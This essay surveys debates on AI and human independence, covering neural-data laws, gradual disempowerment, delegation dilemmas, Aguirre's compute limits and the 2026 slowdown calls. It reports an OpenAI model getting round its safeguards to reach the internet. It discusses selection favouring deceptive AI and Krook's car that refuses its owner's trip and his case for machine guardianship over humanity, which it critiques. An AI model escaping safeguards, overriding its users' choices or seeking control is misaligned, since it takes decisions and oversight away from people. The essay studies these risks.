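Most of these details come from Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, a guide for businesses. It dates Connecticut's law to July 2025, but Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, testimony to Vermont's legislature, gives July 2026. So does the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, which also explains the weakness in Montana's law. Legislators there added neural data to a genetic privacy statute, so the law may apply only to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) gives January 2028 as the starting date for Vermont's law, while National Law Review's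 *Adding to the Count* (2026) gives January 2027.

Experts disagree about whether neural data needs its own laws. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, thinks it does. In the Politico article, she calls data about what people think and feel the most intimate there is. She thinks such laws might be possible even while people disagree about privacy in general.

Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts at present, and that companies can learn what it does reveal in other ways. Smartwatches and rings that track sleep and stress already collect such information. If new laws are needed, she would prefer that they cover inferences about people's mental states, regardless of the data companies use to make them.

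Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's bill, responds to the first part of Wexler's argument. In Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*, she asks what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today. This is a good reason to protect the data before anyone can interpret it. But Wexler's approach would do more for most people now, because an AI assistant can infer a great deal about someone's mood and plans from what they type, without a sensor near their head. Legislators can combine the two approaches, as in Vermont, where the law classes neural data as sensitive and also, according to the National Law Review, counts inferences about a person as personal data.

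Neither approach limits the company's control over the implant itself. Consent rules restrict what a company may learn from an implant, but they don't require it to keep the implant working, hold down its price or let the user refuse an update. The state laws wouldn't have saved Leggett's device. Supporters of augmentation could answer that people should own their implants outright, run the software themselves and have a legal right to repairs. Those are sensible demands, but a person couldn't secure them by augmenting herself, because they depend on outside protection of the kind that lets a patient refuse her surgeon.

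Schneider, who rejects the claim that people must merge with AI to survive, thinks supporters of augmentation have their own reasons to worry about abusive platforms gaining control of people's thought data and using it to manipulate them. She says this would ruin what transhumanists (people who want to improve human beings through technology) hope for.

### Enlarging a person's judgment or replacing it

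A person could own her implant, remain the same person and still have lost what she wanted to protect. If the implant does her thinking, she keeps up with the machines only by being carried along. One way to tell augmentation from absorption is to ask whether the implant enlarges her own judgment or replaces it. It enlarges her judgment if it helps her see more, consider more or carry out more of what she decides, and replaces it if it makes the decision and leaves her only to go along.

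Noland Arbaugh's implant does well on this test. Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink device in January 2024. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a Life magazine cover story, that a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and the device sends his intentions to a computer. When he plays chess, he studies the board and plans his attack, and the implant moves the piece. Before the operation he had to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant has given him far more power to act on his own judgment without replacing it. He still depends on Neuralink, however, and the test does not measure whether he is free from domination.

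The chess example is too weak to support Vance's description of Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh's position would be very different if the implant also suggested the moves, and even more so if the suggestions felt like his own ideas.

An AI assistant outside the skull can do much worse. The Nation's article describes a class of 350 students at Case Western Reserve University whose instructors had told them not to use AI. When asked whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This doesn't establish how many students did it, since many may have been thinking of the same few classmates. But a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has let it choose the argument, the evidence and the conclusion, which the exercise was meant to teach her to choose herself. If she had written a draft and asked the same chatbot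 for objections, it could have improved her judgment. The test therefore applies to how someone uses a device, and a device isn't more dangerous just because it is inside the body.

Supporters of augmentation can object that the test puts the boundary of the person in the wrong place. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the head. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories. In their view, the notebook is part of his memory. By the same reasoning, an artificial part that a person relied on constantly could be part of her judgment rather than a replacement for it.

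Otto, however, wrote the notebook himself, and it doesn't change unless he changes it. An assistant or implant that a company trains and updates reflects other people's choices. The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because he trusts it without checking, but that trust would also make him easy to mislead if someone else could edit the pages. An addition to the mind is more plausibly a person's own if it serves her aims and she can find and correct its mistakes.

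This condition becomes very hard to meet in a full merger with a superintelligence. To be the machines' peer, a person needs the artificial part to do thinking that her brain can't do and therefore can't check. If she limits it to work she can follow, she keeps her judgment but falls behind. She could enlarge her judgment slowly, understanding each addition before accepting the next, much as Chalmers would replace a brain. She could then remain the author of what she became, as long as nobody hurried her. But Phoenix expects that a colleague will get the chip first, and an employer with a deadline may not care which of them understands the work.

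## The case that competition will erode individual independence

The most pessimistic view of individual independence is that competition could lead people to lose control of their lives to machines without any takeover. Firms, governments and individuals would each keep making choices that seemed sensible at the time. For example, an employer might wish his staff well but not care whether they understand their own work, because a rival will take the contract if he misses his deadline.

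Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their term for a loss of human influence as institutions replace people with more competitive machines. They assume only that AI will keep improving until machines outdo people in almost every role, not that its abilities will jump suddenly. They think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction, although they believe people can still prevent it.

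### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and governments often give people roughly what they want. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without human work, so those who run them have to treat people well enough to keep them working. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a blog post about reactions to their paper, Kulveit says civilisation serves humans mostly because they are extremely useful to it, and he would expect it to serve them less if they stopped being useful.

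Some historical evidence supports this. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. But being useful isn't enough to protect people, since slaveholders depended on slaves' labour and used force to get it. Workers and taxpayers gained influence when they could withhold what others needed. This doesn't undermine the pessimistic argument, because people whose work nobody needs would gain no influence by withholding it.

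### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

Most of the modern economy consists of people making things for other people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the new tasks as well. Firms could copy a trained system for the price of the computers to run it, and would avoid the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that apply to human staff. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business.

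Expectations could speed this up. If students think machines will design buildings by the time they qualify, fewer will train as architects, and firms will have to turn to machines sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a simplified model in which wages rise for a time and then collapse, even before machines can do everything. If the model is roughly right, rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

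People might still live well under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, with plenty of money from investments or the state but a shrinking say in what the economy produces. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford even necessities, because machines can use land, energy and raw materials more profitably.

Culture has depended on people too, since ideas have always needed human minds to carry them. This has limited how harmful ideas can become, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed most stories and arguments, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 an erratic, sometimes hostile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations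 with it, and companies trained later models on text that included those posts. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model, Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney.

People might not notice that they were losing control of their culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and cultural policy, points out that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. If AI slowly changed someone's tastes, she would find that she wanted different things. Frankfurt's critics raised the same difficulty about a single person's manipulated desires. This difficulty also makes this part of the argument hard to test, because the public would be content whether or not the argument was right.

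Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resist orders they think are wrong. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines for policing would have fewer reasons to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because its income comes from oil or similar sources.

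*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, takes this comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for free health care and many public jobs, but citizens have little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose their political voice than that they would fall into poverty. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil.

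Governments that wanted to keep people in these roles might feel unable to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states compete because no higher authority protects them, whether or not they want to dominate anyone. A state's power used to depend on its wealth and population, but they expect it to depend increasingly on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They therefore advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into military command. A government that follows this advice will need fewer soldiers who could refuse an order.

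Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one institution to correct another for long. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. Even a well-meant remedy can move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People would then get all their income from a government that no longer depended on them for revenue.

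The government might also lose the staff who could change its policies. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that repeated emergencies would draw analysts away from long-term work until nobody was left who could challenge the machines' recommendations. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people keep a formal way to contest decisions. These figures come from a simulation built on the paper's assumptions, so they aren't forecasts.

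### Why obedient machines might not be enough

Competition could erode individual independence even if no machine wanted power or disobeyed anyone. Suppose every AI system in a town does what its user asks. A developer tells his system to cut costs, and it replaces his architects. The planning office tells its system to clear the backlog, and it approves applications within seconds, in a format that only other machines can easily read. The council tells its system to raise revenue, and it recommends courting a data centre that will pay more tax than all the residents together. Ten years later, although no machine has malfunctioned and nobody has lied to her, one of the architects can't find work, follow a planning application or interest the council in her complaints.

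"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system would not be enough, because the institutions that give the instructions could gradually stop doing what people want. Some already profit from things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and aligned AI would help them do so more effectively.

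*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critique written as rough notes, disputes this. Its author accepts that people could lose power without any machine seeking it, but thinks the convincing versions of this scenario mostly require at least somewhat misaligned machines. A superintelligent adviser that was truthful and cared about the council's real interests would have warned it what the data centre would do to the town. The author also doubts that moderate misalignment would last, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would help fix the problem, and if they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of machines seeking power.

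This is a good reason to think better alignment would help even against gradual disempowerment. But the council would have to act on the warning, and it might accept the data centre anyway if the next town was ready to take it. The author grants that there could be coherent cases in which everyone loses power even though the technical problem is solved, but considers them much less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

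### Older arguments from natural selection

Others reached similar conclusions earlier by reasoning from evolution. When many varieties copy themselves and compete, those that spread best crowd out the rest, and they may not be the ones people value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to minds in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. In a future where minds can copy and alter themselves, he argued, those that spend time on art, play or friendship could lose ground to those that only work, unless these pleasures also bring some competitive advantage. Minds might even replace their own parts with more efficient modules until no conscious being is left. Kulveit and colleagues recall that Bostrom, in a 2014 book, called such a civilisation a "Disneyland with no children". His argument assumes that nobody can restrain competition. He thought that preventing this outcome might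 require a "singleton", a single authority able to make and enforce decisions at the highest level, such as a world government.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of "ems", or uploaded people. He assumes that firms can copy ems cheaply and compete in largely free markets, so wages fall to little more than the cost of running an em. Most of the population consists of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Ordinary humans are too slow to compete for jobs, which ruins those who depend on wages. But Hanson expects many humans to live well on their investments, because he also assumes that ems will generally respect property.

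In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to AI systems. Companies and armies keep the systems that serve them best and abandon the others. Over many rounds, traits such as deceiving people or gathering resources could spread because they help a system survive, even if nobody chose them. Hendrycks assumes that there are many varied systems, that newer ones keep replacing older ones, and that competition is too strong for people to select only the safe ones. His argument depends most on the last assumption. Selection can also produce obedience, as it did when people bred dogs, so a few companies under firm rules might be able to breed obedient machines.

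Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on weaker assumptions than any of these. It doesn't require uploads or self-copying machines, as long as institutions that keep people lose out to institutions that replace them. The section "Does competition leave room for people who hold back?" covers how strong that pressure is, including in Lo and Zhao's formal model.

### The choice between worse results and obedience

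Krook applies the argument to a single person, who must either do worse or submit to the machine, a choice he calls a catch-22. In his example, a self-driving car tasked with keeping people from harm refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the night is rainy and the roads are dangerous. She may well be safer at home, but she no longer gets to decide whether the party is worth the risk.

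This is less of a dilemma for someone who values deciding for its own sake, like an architect who prefers her own floor plan to a cleverer one. Krook assumes that we can tell which result is worse without asking who decided, but many people care who chooses their career or husband. A machine might find a woman a better match, but the marriage would not be her own choice. Such people may gladly accept poorer results to keep their independence.

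In other matters she may care only about the outcome. Hardly anyone takes medicine for the satisfaction of working out the dose. If she lets a machine calculate it, she gives up nothing she values, provided she can still tell whether it is serving her and can stop using it. Krook's two options leave out this kind of division, in which she chooses the ends and delegates some of the means. (The section "Does a person who takes a machine's advice stay in charge?" covers how well people manage it.)

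Someone who insists on deciding for herself faces a real dilemma when her choices endanger other people. An insurance study that Krook cites found that Waymo's driverless cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If those figures hold generally, someone who drives for pleasure is putting pedestrians at risk, and her love of deciding for herself is a weak justification for that risk.

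The dilemma also becomes real when others can penalize individuals for refusing to rely on the machines. Krook expects institutions to come to prefer the machines' decisions. Insurers could then charge human drivers more than they can afford, and clients could refuse any building that a machine had not checked. The architect could value her own judgment as highly as ever and still lose work by relying on it. So the individual dilemma is most serious if Kulveit and colleagues are right about institutions.

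Krook goes further, claiming that a machine would be entirely justified in placing humanity under a conservatorship because it would make better decisions than people would. But courts use conservatorships as a last resort, for people who can't protect their own interests. If better judgment were enough to justify a conservatorship, almost every adult would need one, since someone else could nearly always make a better decision about their money or health.

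His main example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under her father's control while still performing around the world. Her case shows how hard it can be to regain control after losing it. Spears at least had a judge to appeal to and a large public campaign supporting her. Someone under a machine's guardianship would need courts and a public that still had influence, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose both.

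### Humanity's influence and one person's freedom

Even if humanity loses its influence, individuals might not lose their autonomy. The architect has almost no influence over the economy or the state today, and her vote has never decided an election, but she is still autonomous. She might go on living much as she does now even if machines ran everything around her.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, distinguishes the ways a chatbot can disempower one user in one situation, such as distorting her view of reality or leading her to value judgments that aren't really hers, from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and affects the structure of society. The study also describes how the first could contribute to the second. If teams of people and AI served distorted values but worked faster than people alone, they could win the competition,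 and more and more of the important work would serve those values.

Even if the architect kept her own judgment, her freedom to refuse a client or a machine would still depend on courts and laws, which in turn depend on people's collective influence. If people lost that influence, she might keep all her present choices, but only because whoever controlled the courts and police allowed her to, in which case, on Pettit's view, she would already have lost her freedom.

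Humanity could also keep its influence while most individuals lose theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI to advise them. It predicts that power will instead pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. Its rough guess is that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

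This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it doesn't show that the architect would keep any. She would have no more say under a few dozen powerful people than under machines that nobody controlled.

The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. The author thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned machines, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares people who insist on deciding to a ten-year-old making big decisions. This makes sense if all that matters is how good the decisions are. But people who want to be their own masters also care about who decides, and a machine they can't overrule would still be their master even if it were kind and decided well.

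A lot therefore depends on whether people could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where humanity has lost both its influence and any realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this test, because people may still have the right to decide, a substitute for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why all three might weaken, but don't show how far or how fast.

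### Whether people could still steer the machines

Even if people stop working, they may still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that income would then flow to the owners of capital, who are human and could spend it as they wanted. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might hold those wages down, and governments could tax them heavily. As consumers, owners would also decide which films, news and companions machines produced. Some would fall for products that exploited them, but others could see how badly this turned out and copy people who were doing well.

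This is a strong reply to the economic part of the argument, because losing wages doesn't by itself move wealth from people to machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human and owned their factories, so the comparison shows that old owners can lose to new ones more clearly than it shows that owners can lose to machines. Most people also own too little for their spending to direct much. (The section "Can people who no longer compete keep an income and property?" covers the dispute over property.)

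Votes don't depend on wealth, at least formally. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and even explain what the law is. Voters would find such a government hard to understand and therefore hard to correct. In response, the critic proposes giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests.

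A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about the paper, makes a similar proposal for AI in general. The AI would be an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair carried by others. The commenter admits that nobody yet has a technical plan for this. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates among the ideas worth exploring. A delegate could help the architect follow planning law that she could no longer read for herself. It would protect her less if a developer could afford a much better one, or if the council no longer had to listen to either of them.

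### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios describe feedback that worsens the danger from a technology but leave out much of what societies do to hold it back. People form movements, pass laws and fight over new technologies, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing their place to machines could lead people to resist before the machines were able to replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from it, as well as from AI itself.

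He is right that the paper says little about how strong such resistance might be. But his claim that it depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition is less fair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask directly why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a government with AI-run police could prevent unrest. Upheaval might win people lasting protections, but it might also lead a frightened government to decide that it needed more surveillance.

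*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that coordination is likely to be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promises. Because the change would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and use AI to help them respond.

In trying to make the strongest case for the paper, the same post also gives one of the best answers to this optimism. In its scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. People who insist on truthful AI fall behind because they start fewer AI companies and use AI less, or else they change their beliefs to fit what they have to do to succeed. Everyone could be warned, but fewer and fewer people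 would want to listen. The author still finds this threat less convincing than a seizure of power by people or machines, but found the case stronger than expected.

These two pictures differ mainly in how much competition there is. Five governments can reach an agreement that hundreds of firms and millions of customers can't, at least without someone to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. An architect who keeps to her own rules is in a similar position to the countries that adopt them, but with much less bargaining power.

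## The case that independence needs collective limits on AI

If the architect loses her independence because her rivals ignore the limits she keeps, a rule that binds them too might protect it. Supporters of such rules accept much of the pessimistic account of competition, but deny that people have to compete without limits. They argue that individuals can't stay independent through their own resolve, but that a society can make independence possible by restricting which machines anyone builds or what anyone uses them for. Some communities, such as the Amish, already restrict technology among their own members, but they can't impose those limits on the outsiders they compete with.

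### Why both people delegate when neither wants to

Suppose two architects compete for the same clients. Each can either restrain her use of AI and do the design herself, or delegate the design to a machine. The invented scores below count both an architect's income and the value she puts on doing her own work. The first architect's score comes first in each pair.

| | Second architect restrains | Second architect delegates |
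|---|---|---|
| **First architect restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First architect delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two freelancers compete for the same commissions, and each could delegate her work to AI. If neither delegates, they share the commissions and keep their skills. If only one delegates, she works faster and takes most of the clients. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage, and both have given up work they valued.

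The first architect does better by delegating, whatever her rival does. If the rival shows restraint, the first architect gets 4 by delegating and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival delegates, the first architect gets 2 by delegating and 1 by showing restraint. The rival reasons the same way, so they each get 2, although they would each get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise wouldn't solve it, because each would gain by breaking her word.

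A penalty could make restraint the better choice for both architects. If their profession takes *p* points from anyone who delegates, delegating yields 4 − *p* against a rival who restrains and 2 − *p* against one who delegates. Restraint is better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1. Both then restrain, neither loses points, and each gets 3, so each has a reason to vote for a rule that restricts her.

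An architect's private resolve not to delegate to AI works like a penalty for delegating that only she faces. If she hates delegating enough, she will hold back without any rule, but her payoff is still only 1 if her rival delegates.

The result depends on the scores. If AI made everyone so much better off that mutual delegation was worth more than 3 each, a rule against it would hurt both architects. Two architects who expected to compete for decades might also keep an informal bargain, since each could punish the other for breaking it, but that is harder among thousands of strangers.

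### Aguirre's proposal to keep AI a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people throughout society will delegate more and more to machines because "they cannot afford not to". He imagines a chief executive whose competitors all use machine advisers. Her own system keeps giving good advice, but she can't follow how it gets its results, and eventually she does little more than click to approve them.

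Unlike the tool optimists, Aguirre doesn't think obedient machines would solve the problem. He compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors under bylaws that require the company to do what the fern wants. The comparison exaggerates, since people can give instructions and set up institutions to check the results. Aguirre thinks people can stay in charge only if nobody builds a superintelligence, at least until they know how to control one.

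Aguirre would base the rules on three properties. A system is strong in acting without supervision if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It is strong in generality if it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, as the language model GPT-4 can. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. Each example lacks at least one of the other properties. Aguirre considers the combination of all three the most dangerous because it would let machines replace people wholesale.

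His rules become stricter as a system combines more of these properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
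| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre speaks of prohibiting machines with all three properties, but his table would permit a smaller one if its developer could guarantee control. This might still amount to a ban for now, because he doesn't think developers can give that guarantee yet.

For an AI tool to be under guaranteed human control, Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, people must be centrally involved in what it does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the tool does act by itself, its developer must state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the tool down. Programmers can prove only simple properties of fairly short programs, and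 Aguirre admits that extending this to advanced AI is very ambitious.

Aguirre proposes two limits on computation, which developers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. He would cap the total used to train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster of chips running at that speed would reach the training limit in about four months.

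He thinks governments could enforce these limits because few companies can make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular permission to keep computing, so a regulator could stop a system by withholding permission. They could also build chips that confirm their location by responding to a signed message. A chip that responds quickly enough can't be far from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

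Aguirre also wants companies to be liable for what their machines do. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim wouldn't have to prove fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share this liability, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Companies could avoid the stricter regime by keeping a system small, weak, narrow or largely unable to act without people, or by proving it safe. If legislators passed clearer liability rules, courts could begin to apply them while governments negotiated the rest.

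The computing limits might not stay effective. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but would then have to police smaller and more ordinary clusters of computers.

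The limits alone wouldn't keep the architect independent either. Aguirre expects even permitted tools to displace many workers and become very good at manipulating people. He therefore also proposes some form of universal income or assets, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests before their makers'. Under that duty, her assistant couldn't secretly favour materials from companies that pay its developer.

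### Legal protections for human decisions

Lawmakers can protect human judgment by reserving certain decisions for people, without stopping anyone from building powerful machines. California did this in several fields in 2026. A health care law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, completely to AI.

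The law on firing, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. They may rely primarily on one if a person corroborates the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a written notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

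The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, so a hurried manager could approve it without learning anything new. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, though people who sue can seek further damages. Once someone has shown that a system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that the system wasn't the main basis or that a proper review took place.

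Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his objection that the bill imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law leaves out many of the decisions that shape a career and does not stop employers from replacing staff with machines. A companion law requires employers only to state in mass layoff notices when automation is the cause.

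SB 947 requires a human boss to take part in the decision, but the boss keeps most of the power that Pettit would call domination of the employee.

A right to refuse AI would go further. An employee could decline to use an AI system without losing her job, and someone applying for a public benefit could insist on dealing with a human official. SB 947 creates neither right. The European Union's data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but that right doesn't let an employee refuse to work with AI.

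Even a full right to refuse AI would protect people only from those obliged to honor it. The architect works for herself, so no employer can force AI on her, but her clients can still go to competitors who use it. To change the scores in the table, a rule would also have to bind those competitors, for instance by requiring a human architect to make and take responsibility for certain design decisions in every building.

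### The 2026 calls to slow development

The companies building the most capable systems face the same dilemma as the architects. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and for government powers to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

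In November 2026, ABC News reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite calls for a slowdown (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now propose limits on how far machines may surpass human intelligence. They would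 raise these limits as safety methods improve.

These remain voluntary measures and proposals. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during its delay, and that Amodei says only a law can ensure every company complies. He wants Congress to require independent testing and restrict how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The outlet's Chinese edition reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that he proposes an initial legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor.

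OpenAI agrees that, without shared rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones, but doesn't say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It proposes measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between companies. Aguirre's computing limits are a cruder guide to intelligence, but inspectors could check them more easily.

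A private agreement among competitors to slow down could also be illegal, because a court might treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law requiring the slowdown would remove both the legal risk and the temptation to cheat.

### Whether rival states would keep to limits

No government has the authority to fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can stop states from seeking military dominance through AI. They expect states to restrain one another by threat. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could disrupt training with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

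This would enforce limits without requiring trust, but it would depend on governments correctly judging what their rivals were building. A mistaken attack could start a war. It also wouldn't do much for the architect, because it deters states from dominating each other but leaves each free to use AI on its own citizens.

Aguirre replies that racing doesn't offer the prize states imagine, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, the state that builds it first loses too. Racing alone might then be worth 2 to a state in the table, instead of 4. Each state would prefer to restrain itself if the other did, because 3 is better than 2, but would still race if it expected the other to race, because 2 is better than 1. Neither would need the threat of punishment to keep an agreement, but each would need convincing evidence that the other was keeping it.

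Aguirre therefore wants an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to receive reports directly from the chips. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced hardware. The plan could work if both governments came to share his view of the danger. If one of them believed it could control a superintelligence, the score for racing alone would go back to 4, and inspectors might discover the cheating only after it had begun.

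### Who would hold the power, and what people would give up

Anyone who can switch off the world's most powerful computers has a great deal of power. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his plan looks much like nationalising computation, but he thinks this is safer than a merger between governments and the companies that own the most powerful AI. The regulator he proposes would see how much computing a company did but not its data, and the chips could require permission from several authorities at once. Such safeguards are what matters on Pettit's view, but courts and voters would have to be strong enough to enforce them, and the pessimists expect AI to weaken both.

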